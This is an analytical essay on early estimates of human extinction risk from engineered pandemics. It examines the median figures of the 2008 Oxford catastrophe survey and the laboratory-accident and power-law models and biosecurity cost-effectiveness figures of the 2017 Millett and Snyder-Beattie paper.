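# Early estimates of human extinction risk from engineered pandemics: the 2008 Oxford survey and the 2017 Millett and Snyder-Beattie paper

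## The 2008 Oxford survey and the 2% figure

An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a disease agent that people have deliberately modified or made. Most early estimates of the chance that one could kill everyone come from two sources. The first is an informal survey at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, where the median answer was a 2% chance of extinction by 2100. The second is a 2017 paper in *Health Security* by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which gives the 2% figure alongside far lower ones from simple models. Neither source accounts for help from AI systems, so later writers can use both as a pre-AI baseline.

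Three terms are easy to confuse. Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies within a stated period. Existential risk also includes outcomes in which some people survive but humanity never recovers, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. Global catastrophic risk is the chance of a worldwide disaster that need not kill everyone. A disease that killed half of all people, for example, would be an unprecedented catastrophe but would leave billions alive. According to a 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition, and only some global catastrophes would end in extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 100 million deaths.

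No disease has ever wiped out humanity, so nobody can find the risk by counting past cases. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) distinguishes two notions of probability. On the frequentist account, a probability reflects how often something has happened in past observations. On the Bayesian account, it measures how strongly someone believes that a thing will happen. That person starts from a prior belief and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Only the Bayesian account fits an event that has never happened, but the less evidence there is, the more the result depends on the prior belief. A figure such as 2% by 2100 therefore expresses somebody's degree of belief. It can be well or badly reasoned, but survival to 2100 would not show whether it was right, since someone who had put the risk at one in a million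 would also have expected survival.

### Guesses before 2008

The best-known earlier numbers were personal judgements about humanity's overall prospects, with no separate figure for disease. The philosopher John Leslie wrote in 1996 that the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent" (quoted in Aird's 2020 public database of such estimates). In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but gave no time frame. He repeated this judgement in a later article for IEET, an institute for technology ethics. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave "our present civilization" no better than even odds of lasting the century, an estimate about civilisation rather than the species. The Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006) used a 10% chance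 of extinction by the century's end. In *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) explain that Nicholas Stern chose the figure to support a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit's value is reduced for each year it lies in the future. Aird leaves the figure out of the database because Stern did not mean it as an estimate.

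### The conference and the questionnaire

The Global Catastrophic Risk Conference ran in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Nick Bostrom, director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised it. Two weeks before the conference, *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts* (Patterson, 2008) quoted him ranking biological weapons and pandemic disease high among the catastrophes to expect in the near to middle term.

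Participants received an informal questionnaire that asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the results in a report of five pages. For each of eight causes, people gave a probability at three levels of severity: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. They also gave an overall probability of extinction. These were the medians:

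| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
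| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall risk of extinction before 2100 | – | – | 19% |

Participants estimated deaths from the single biggest pandemic, but total deaths from all wars and all acts of nuclear terrorism. Sandberg and Bostrom do not define "engineered", so participants may have had different events in mind, such as a terrorist release, a state weapon or an accidental leak of a modified virus. A biological weapon released by an army could count as both war and an engineered pandemic.

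The estimate covers the 92 years from 2008 to 2100, so a 2% risk spread evenly comes to about 0.022% a year, or 1 in 4,600. Participants were not asked to assume an even spread, though, and anyone who expected biotechnology to become steadily more dangerous would have put most of the risk in the later decades.

The median participant thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people (60% against 30%). But they thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as a natural one to kill a billion people (10% against 5%), and forty times as likely to cause human extinction (2% against 0.05%).

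### What the table implies

Any event that kills everyone also kills at least a billion people. For one person's beliefs, therefore:

P(extinction) = P(at least a billion dead) × P(extinction, given at least a billion dead)

Dividing the survey's extinction figure by its billion-deaths figure gives the probability that a pandemic that kills a billion people goes on to cause extinction. This is one in five for an engineered pandemic (2% divided by 10%) and one in a hundred for a natural one (0.05% divided by 5%). Read this way, the survey implies that an engineered pandemic that had already killed a billion people would be twenty times as likely as a natural one to kill everyone else.

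One in five is a high estimate. Rowe and Beard consider extinction from a pandemic pathogen extremely unlikely, because people are widely scattered and there are natural limits on how well a pathogen can both spread and kill. Anyone who accepts the estimate must think that engineering can overcome most of those obstacles.

It is not clear that any participant did accept it. The division works for one person's answers, but the published figures are medians, and the median for a billion deaths may come from a different person than the median for extinction. Three invented respondents show what can go wrong:

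| Respondent | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction, given a billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 2% | 1 in 2 |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 100 |
| C | 40% | 20% | 1 in 2 |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 1 in 2 |

The medians match the survey's 10% and 2%, but nobody in this group puts the chance of extinction after a billion deaths at one in five, and the typical member puts it at one in two. Dividing the medians can also give too high a figure. If A had answered 2% and 2%, and C had answered 40% and 2%, the medians would stay the same, but the typical ratio would drop to one in twenty. The survey's medians for superintelligent AI suggest that the real data have a similar problem. They are 5% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction, so the same division would make extinction certain once an AI disaster had killed a billion people.

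The overall figure of 19% raises a similar problem, because it is higher than the medians for the individual risks imply. The eight extinction medians add up to 17.58%, or 16.58% without the 1% for nuclear war, which the row for all wars already includes. If the seven remaining risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is about 15.6%.

Part of the gap may reflect dangers outside the list. Sandberg and Bostrom did not intend the list to cover all the biggest risks, and respondents wrote in others, including totalitarian world government, climate disasters, ecological or resource crunches, and threats that nobody can yet specify. But medians alone can produce such a gap. If one person fears AI most, another nanotechnology and another war, the median for each cause stays low while everyone's total is high. For the same reason, dividing 2% by 19% does not show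 that participants attributed about a tenth of the total risk to engineered pandemics.

### Who answered, and how many

Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people replied. The number in circulation, 13, comes from a footnote to the post in which Michael Aird introduced his database (MichaelA, 2020, *Database of existential risk estimates*). Aird reports there that the appendix to Beard, Rowe and Fox's article gives 13 participants. Rowe and Beard's 2018 working paper, a forerunner of that article, contains an earlier version of the appendix, which describes the survey as an informal poll of conference participants and gives no head count. Aird also found a remark in the article's appendix that the survey set no time frame, but Sandberg and Bostrom write "before 2100" in their opening paragraph, so the appendix is open to question. The best figure available is therefore 13, but it rests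 on a secondary source. The original report does show the individual answers, as grey dots around a bar for each median, with the dots moved slightly apart so that they do not hide one another.

If 13 is right, and if all 13 people answered the question, the 2% median is the seventh-highest answer, which is one person's guess. Even if the 13 had been drawn at random from a larger group of experts, the estimate would be imprecise. An interval that captured the larger group's median with at least 95% confidence would have to run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, which is most of the range. The sample was also not random, because the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe, and Aird warns that people who make such estimates tend to be unusually worried about the subject to begin with. The report contains no breakdown by profession, so a reader cannot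 tell whether any of the respondents worked on infectious disease.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", first because the medians exclude non-responses, although some people may have left a box empty to mean zero. If four of 13 respondents skipped the extinction box because they thought the event impossible, the published median would be the fifth-lowest of the nine written answers. Counting the blanks as zeros would lower it to the third-lowest. Blanks meaning zero would be most likely in the extinction column, where zero is the most natural answer, and leaving them out could only raise the published figure.

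Their other reason is bias in the answers. They mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when a question splits it into named parts, and the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Examples would have come to mind easily at a four-day meeting about catastrophes. They also mention "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism", but do not say whether the errors make the estimates too high or too low overall.

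Respondents also suggested policies, and biotechnology featured prominently in them. One proposal was global governance of biotechnology, with legislation and enforcement, or an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel. Sandberg and Bostrom record much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. At least some of the group that produced the 2% figure therefore regarded deliberate misuse as a practical problem for governments.

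### Polling as a method

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards and graded the methods behind them on rigor, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and how useful their results are for policy and communication. Of their 66 sources, 45% relied at least in part on subjective opinion. They list the Oxford survey as an example of simple aggregation, in which researchers collect opinions and take the median.

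The argument for aggregation is that crowds can be wise. If each person has some slight access to the truth and judges independently, individual errors tend to cancel out and the median moves towards the right answer as the group grows. Both conditions look doubtful here. It is hard to see what evidence could have given conference-goers even slight access to the true probability of human extinction. Their answers may not have been independent either, because, as Beard and colleagues point out, people who fill in a survey at a conference can influence one another. Online anonymity would help only a little in a close-knit field whose members already know each other's views. When a whole group leans the same way, adding more of its members can make the result worse.

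Beard and colleagues also observe that group medians do not combine as one person's probabilities do. In their example, multiplying a group's median probability that someone builds superintelligence by its median probability that superintelligence would then cause extinction can give a substantially different result from the group's median answer when asked directly about extinction from superintelligence. The one-in-five ratio for engineered pandemics has the same problem because it divides one group median by another.

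Survey answers can depend as much on who is asked as on how they are asked. The Oxford survey's median estimate for a natural disease killing a billion people was 5%. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work in which the risk researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about the same event, and they disputed that it could ever happen. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them work through what properties such a disease would need. Afterward, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time. The Oxford participants did no such exercise, which might have raised or lowered their estimates.

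For all this, simple polls do not come out at the bottom. Beard and colleagues grade the relevant methods as follows:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple opinion polls | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

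A toy model is a deliberately simple calculation that uses past data and a few assumptions to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. Beard and colleagues classify Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models as toy models. Their main criticism of such models is that the results look objective but depend heavily on the modeller's choices. For example, two groups of researchers used the same toy model to estimate the chance that influenza experiments would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Toy models also tend to rely on the future resembling the past, which is a problem for a technology that changes quickly.

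The low grade for toy models is a reason not to assume that a calculation is sounder than a poll. But the grades are themselves informal judgements, and not very stable ones. In the 2018 working paper, Rowe and Beard rated both extrapolation from data and modelling "High" for rigour, above the "Medium" for unstructured polls. The published article kept the polls at "Medium" but put extrapolation and toy models together at "Low", which reversed the ranking, although the categories had also changed somewhat between versions.

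One advantage of the survey is that its respondents directly estimated the probability of extinction, which is the quantity people want to know. Records of past outbreaks or attacks can at most indicate how often very large ones occur, and somebody must still guess what share of those would end in extinction. Respondents also gave separate estimates for lesser disasters, which partly meets the demand in Baum (2020), *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, that estimates should take account of severity.

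The other argument for using the survey is that there was hardly anything else. Five years after the conference, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) wrote in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* that no estimate of human extinction rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. Rowe and Beard accept that a survey of this kind can serve as a "first step" where information is very scarce. Aird calls many such estimates little more than quick guesses, but thinks they are probably better than words like "plausible", which commit the speaker to almost nothing.

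How much these arguments matter depends on how the estimates are used. Rowe and Beard distinguish estimates for prediction, which have to be accurate, from estimates for setting priorities, which need only rank the dangers correctly. The survey's ranking is strongest on pandemics. Participants judged extinction from an engineered pandemic forty times as likely as extinction from a natural one, so a tenfold error in either figure alone would leave the engineered pandemic ahead. A cost-benefit calculation also requires the size of the risk, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the 2% in a calculation of that kind in 2017.

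## Three estimates in the 2017 paper

According to Hulme, in *Defusing Biological Bombs*, Piers Millett spent more than a decade working on the UN treaty that bans biological weapons. By 2017 he and Andrew Snyder-Beattie were researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, whose director had organised the Oxford conference nine years earlier. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), they asked whether it is worth spending money to reduce the chance that a disease ends humanity, given how small that chance presumably is.

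Their paper appeared in an issue of *Health Security* on global catastrophic biological risks. A working definition of these risks from that issue, quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*, covers sudden, widespread disasters that governments and the private sector could not control even together. The Future of Humanity Institute had two other papers in the issue. In one, an essay, the same two researchers argue that human technology is a more likely source of a global biological catastrophe than nature.

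To compare costs, Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed probabilities. For small attacks, they could count past cases: 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and 18 known or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. None of these came close to causing extinction, so they estimated that risk with three rough methods. They describe the results as initial guesses that might be right to an order of magnitude.

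### Could a disease kill everyone?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie begin with good reasons to doubt that a disease could cause human extinction. Like Rowe and Beard, they cite scattered populations and natural limits on deadly pathogens. They add that the disease would have to infect people with rare genetic resistance and get past detection, treatment and every other countermeasure.

However, disease has wiped out whole species, mostly amphibians but also a rat species on Christmas Island. It has also nearly wiped out some human populations. European diseases killed an estimated 86% of the Massachusett people and 98% of the Western Abenaki. These were small groups that met several new diseases at once without immunity. Even so, a disease that killed 98% of the 7 billion people in the paper's calculations would leave 140 million alive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry most that biotechnology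 could combine traits that have so far occurred only in separate diseases.

Somebody would also have to want such a weapon, or build it without caring about the result. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to make one, but they think a government could be tempted to do so as a deterrent. They cite the Soviet programme as a precedent for applying advanced science to weapons. But in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) quotes a bioweapons expert's judgement that 20 years of Soviet work never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also rejects the common claim, repeated in the 2017 paper, that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. If he is right, the paper loses its best-known example of a group with both the motive and some scientific skill.

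### From laboratory accidents to extinction

Model 1 is the Oxford survey. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call its answers subjective and unreliable, partly because the respondents had no training in judging probabilities. In their later calculations, they use 0.05% to 2% as the survey's range. Only the upper figure concerns engineered disease, since the lower one is the median for a natural pandemic.

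Model 2 starts from research on potentially pandemic pathogens, meaning disease agents that could spread uncontrollably among people and cause severe illness. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The National Institutes of Health then paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million to assess the risks and benefits, as CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports. The 2017 paper builds on Gryphon's results in four steps:

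1. Gryphon put the chance that an accident in a US laboratory starts a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year.
2. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, so the authors double the figure.
3. They assume that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States, so they multiply by four. The chance of a pandemic is now 0.016% to 0.8% a year.
4. They assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to existential catastrophe. This gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or between 1 in 62 million and 1 in 1.25 million.

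The starting figure is less reliable than its source suggests. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016), Gryphon's principal investigator, stressed that the study was comparative and aimed to find how risk changes when laboratories work on modified pathogens instead of natural ones. Model 2, however, needs an absolute probability. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017), Gryphon "basically guesses" at this point. The Center calculates that the chance of ten laboratories starting a pandemic over ten years is about 0.4 times the yearly chance of an initial infection at one of them, so any error in that infection rate changes the result in proportion.

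Specialists had already disagreed about these rates, and *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a summary of the dispute. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Tom Inglesby used infection records from high-security laboratories to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory per year of a pandemic that would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, who had run some of the disputed influenza experiments, started from the same data but argued that his laboratory's special precautions made a pandemic much less likely. He estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years, a rate between 3 million and 33 million times lower than theirs. This appears to be the example that Beard, Rowe and Fox use to criticize toy models.

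The two sides' figures would give very different results in Model 2. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working on bird flu modified to spread between mammals as of 2017. If these were all the relevant laboratories in the world, the multiplication by four would drop out. If each also had the risk Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, and the doubling for misuse and the 1 in 10,000 were unchanged, Model 2 would give 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is higher than the published range at both ends. Fouchier's rate would give less than one in ten trillion a year. But the doubling for misuse no longer makes sense when the rate is that low, since better protection against accidents does not make saboteurs proportionally rarer.

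Fouchier's figure is hard to believe as a forecast for the whole field. The same article reports more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including three laboratory-associated SARS outbreaks. None of them started a pandemic, though, and they cannot establish the rate for one kind of experiment. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, two of Gryphon's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), called for more basic research on the subject.

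### The one in 10,000

The last step of Model 2, which uses a figure of 1 in 10,000, matters more than all the others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the figure "somewhat arbitrary" but also excessively conservative, because it has to cover scientists who intend harm and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Gryphon's report doesn't help to estimate it. Gryphon put the deaths from an escaped natural influenza virus at 4 million to 80 million, and Thorstad points out that 80 million was the largest toll it modelled and that the report never mentioned existential risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite a suggestion that a modified pathogen could kill up to a billion people, which is still far short of the whole population.

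Model 2's assumption that one in 10,000 engineered pandemics causes an existential catastrophe accounts for most of the gap between its estimate and the survey's. The two sources roughly agree about how often an engineered pandemic might happen. Model 2's yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8% adds up to between 1.6% and 55% over a century, and the Oxford respondents' median for an engineered pandemic with at least a million deaths was 30%. But dividing the survey's medians, with all the faults of that method, gives one extinction for every 15 such pandemics. Using one in 15 in Model 2 gives a risk of roughly 0.1% to 5% a century, a range that contains the survey's 2%.

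I would not take this as support for the survey. Nobody has data on the step in question, so a reader who thinks one in 15 is absurdly high could just as reasonably choose one in a million as one in 10,000.

### Extending a power law

Model 3 uses records of terrorism and war, in which deaths roughly follow a power law, so each tenfold rise in size cuts the probability by the same factor. If every event has at least one victim, the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is *x* raised to the power −*α*, and a larger *α* makes large events rarer. If *α* is 0.5, about 1 in 30 attacks causes more than 1,000 casualties.

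Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend this line to 5 billion deaths. For terrorism:

(5 billion)^−0.5 × 1 attack a year × 10% = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year

The 10% is their guess at how often an attack of that size would eventually lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society. For war they use an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. They also assume that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of wars on this scale:

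(5 billion)^−0.41 × 0.5 wars a year × 10% × 10% = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year

The 10% factors are guesses, and lowering one to 1% would cut the estimate tenfold. Five billion deaths in 2017 would have left about 2.5 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1950, so a 10% chance of extinction after that is not obviously cautious. Errors in the exponents can change the estimate far more than errors in these factors.

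The terrorism exponent matches a result in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007). They report an exponent of 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks, which corresponds to 0.5 for the number of attacks above a given size. The estimate is based on 19 attacks, with size measured by injuries as well as deaths. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for 5,012 of the about 5,200 casualties, and Clauset and colleagues warn that this figure is too high and that the data are sparse. Sarin is also a chemical, so it cannot spread from person to person as a disease does.

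Their standard error is 0.2. That looks harmless until one raises 5 billion to the power. The effect appears below, along with some changes to the calculation for war:

| Calculation | Exponent | Smallest event | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, as published | 0.5 | 1 casualty | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Terrorism, one standard error lower | 0.3 | 1 casualty | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Terrorism, one standard error higher | 0.7 | 1 casualty | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
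| War, as published | 0.41 | 1 death | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| War, with a realistic minimum | 0.41 | 1,000 deaths | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| War, with later exponents | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,000 deaths | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The range from one standard error below the terrorism estimate to one above spans a factor of more than 7,000. The top of that range is 1.2% per century, close to the survey's estimate, and the bottom matches the lowest figure from Model 2, so the terrorism estimate is too imprecise to count as evidence against either.

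The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but its rate of one attack per year includes hoaxes and failures. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in Gryphon's list killed anyone, so counting only fatal attacks would divide the result by about 40.

The 2017 paper takes its war exponent from the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman's work on interstate wars. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman 2001), a draft of the article that the 2017 paper cites, reports a slope of −0.41 for the years 1820 to 1997. The 2017 formula leaves out the constant in Cederman's equation that sets the height of the line, which amounts to assuming that the smallest war kills one person. The dataset behind the slope, from the Correlates of War project, includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Starting the line at 1,000 deaths makes the estimate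 about 17 times higher.

But 0.41 is an unusually low exponent, which makes giant wars more likely. Clauset and colleagues quote a value for wars equivalent to 0.8. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives a range equivalent to 0.5 to 0.7 from several studies. With the higher minimum and these later exponents, some estimates of the risk are above the published 5 × 10⁻⁷ and others are below it. The published figure is more reasonable than the method used to reach it, because the missing constant lowers the estimate while the low exponent raises it.

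### Where the line should stop

All of this assumes that the power law continues to 5 billion deaths. The largest attack in the terrorism sample had about 5,000 casualties, a millionth of that number. The world wars, the deadliest conflicts in the war data, killed tens of millions.

A pure power law must fail somewhere because the number of people is finite. Under the paper's terrorism formula, about 85% of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people would kill more than 7 billion, the world population used in the calculation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie plainly do not believe this, since they give such attacks only a 10% chance of ending in extinction. With exponents below 1, the average number of deaths per attack is also infinite unless deaths are capped. Their conclusion that most expected deaths come from rare, enormous events may be right in direction, but the size of the effect depends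 on the cap.

A truncated power law deals with this by following the same line up to some size and then falling faster. Depending on where the steeper fall begins, the chance of 5 billion deaths could be lower by a little or by many orders of magnitude. Attackers' limited resources, people's efforts to defend themselves, and the limits of any weapon are all reasons to expect a cut-off well below the world's population. Clauset and colleagues themselves suggest, in a model of how terrorists plan attacks, that the choice of weapon may impose an upper limit on casualties.

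The records cannot show where the limit lies, and it may differ between kinds of violence. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) finds that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, whereas interstate wars carry a persistent risk of further escalation. Attacks with a contagious weapon might follow yet another pattern, since the attacker does not have to reach each victim. That is a fair reason to doubt a low cut-off for biological attacks, but it does not justify trusting a line because it fits 19 mostly small attacks.

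### The estimates side by side

For risks this small, multiplying by 100 converts a yearly risk to a risk per century. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* gives the same century range for Model 2.

| Estimate | Risk per year | Risk per century | The survey's 2% is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: engineered pandemic | – | 2% (by 2100) | – |
| Model 2: laboratory research | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 250 to 12,500 times |
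| Model 3: terrorism | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.014% | about 140 times |
| Model 3: war | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005% | 400 times |

The four estimates in the table cover different risks. The survey covers every way an engineered pandemic might cause extinction, while Model 2 covers only accidents and misuse in one branch of research. Model 2's final step includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. The two parts of Model 3 cover separate routes to disaster, so their risks should be added. Adding Model 2's highest figure as well counts some deliberate attacks twice, but the total is still only 0.027% a century, and the survey's answer is about 74 times higher.

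Future technology may explain part of the remaining gap. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that models built on past data miss "the primary source of future risk", the possibility that advanced biological weapons become much easier to make. The Oxford respondents could take this into account, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie kept it out of their own models because including it would have meant relying on more contentious, qualitative arguments. They do cite Martin Rees's even odds for the survival of civilisation, but present them as a chance of extinction.

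Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that advances in areas such as diagnostics, vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance might also reduce the risk by many orders of magnitude, and they accept that their estimates could be wrong by that much. But they write that uncertainty "is not cause for reassurance". If a model puts the yearly risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. An error in the other direction can lower the model's estimate by at most one in a million, because a probability cannot fall below zero.

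The arithmetic is sound, but both the 1% and the one in a thousand need support. According to Part 13 of the same series, Thorstad argues in Part 12 that the 2017 paper offers little credible support even for its low estimates, and that power-law estimates of this risk face substantial difficulties. Thorstad adds that many of the paper's figures are orders of magnitude below the 1% to 3.3% that leading effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, have given for existential catastrophe from biology by 2100. Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that estimates of a risk should start very low if nobody has shown it to be substantial.

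A reader replied under the post that nobody could have empirical evidence today about what amateur biologists will be able to do in 2085. That is true, and it makes the lack of past catastrophes weaker evidence than Thorstad might like, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the risk. Thorstad's criticism of the models holds up because their low results depend on guesses and fragile exponents. The models don't set an upper limit on the risk, just as the survey doesn't measure it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose to use their conservative figures "until superior models of the risk emerge" and to ask what spending those figures would justify.

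## What the 2017 paper concluded about spending

Millett and Snyder-Beattie compared ways of spending money on biosecurity by what each pays to save one year of human life. Their formula is:

Cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a programme, N is the number of events of a given kind expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each event, and R is the fraction of the risk the programme removes.

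The programme would strengthen health systems for a century. The World Bank had estimated that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years, and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended this to a century and estimated a total cost of roughly $250 billion, assuming that maintenance would cost less than the initial work but that the whole system would need occasional upgrades. They also assumed that the improved systems would cut deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare by 20%.

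Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose the other inputs themselves. For extinction they set R at 1%, since anyone who built a disease to kill everybody would probably design it to get around medical countermeasures. No data support that number, and a value of 0.1% would make the estimated cost per life-year saved ten times as high in every extinction estimate. For L they assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and rounded the result to 10¹⁶ life-years. They counted each death in a smaller attack as 50 lost life-years, so one extinction counts as much as 200 trillion of those deaths.

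With the survey's 2% for engineered pandemics, N is 0.02:

0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01 = 2 × 10¹² life-years saved

$250 billion / (2 × 10¹²) = $0.125 per life-year

The full comparison is as follows:

| Threat | Events per century (N) | Loss per event (L) | Reduction (R) | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological incidents | 100 | 1 to 10 deaths | 20% | $25 million to $250 million |
| Biological events | 10 | 100 to 1,000 deaths | 20% | $2.5 million to $25 million |
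| Biological disasters | 1 | 10,000 to 100,000 deaths | 20% | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Extinction, Model 1 | 0.0005 to 0.02 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Extinction, Model 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extinction, Model 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $18 to $50 |

The lowest cost estimate for disasters is about 150 times the highest one for extinction. Every row uses the same $250 billion, so changing that sum would not change the ranking.

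Model 1's $5 figure uses a risk of 0.0005, which is the survey's median for natural pandemics, so the model's only figure for engineered pandemics is 12.5 cents. The reason for assuming a reduction of only 1%, that a pathogen could be designed to get past medicine, also doesn't apply to natural diseases.

A larger problem is that the table has no row for a pandemic that kills millions without causing extinction, although the World Bank's 20% figure refers to that kind of event. If there is one pandemic per century on the scale of the 1918 flu, which killed more than 50 million people, the formula gives a cost of about $500 per life-year. That is far lower than the cost for any of the smaller threats in the table, and lower than the top of Model 2's range. The paper's claim that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity holds only when the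 comparison is with preventing small and medium-sized attacks.

### Discounting the future

Most policymakers answer to people alive now and in the near future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore repeated the calculation with a discount rate on later costs and benefits. At 1% a year, a benefit a century away counts for 37% of its value, and at 5% it counts for less than 1%.

| Estimate | No discounting | 1% a year | 5% a year |
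|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Model 2 | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Model 3 | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Health planners in rich countries typically consider spending reasonable if it costs less than $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life weighted for health). The estimated cost is below that threshold at both rates in Model 1, but above it in the other two models. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that ordinary health spending is better value under their conservative models.

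Millett and Snyder-Beattie maintain that reducing extinction risk is still more cost-effective than reducing low-casualty threats. This is true for the smallest incidents, but Model 2's upper estimate of $16 million is well above the undiscounted cost of preventing disasters, and Model 3's range overlaps with that cost.

Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% increases the cost per life-year by only about 70%, because the higher rate also reduces the present value of the programme's own cost. At 5%, $250 billion spread evenly over a century is worth about $50 billion today, and a permanent population of 10 billion is worth 200 billion life-years. Removing 1% of a 2% risk then costs about $1,250 per life-year, close to the published $1,300. This calculation assumes the catastrophe would strike immediately. If it could come at any time in the century, the lives saved must also be discounted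 for the wait, and the cost rises to about $6,250 per life-year. Model 1's figure for engineered disease would still be comfortably cost-effective after a similar increase.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie want more research on the risks before anyone commits large sums, because the evidence behind their estimates is weak. They also suggest cheap measures, such as contingency plans for the worst pandemics and more staff for the biological weapons treaty. The treaty's support unit had three people and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that polices chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

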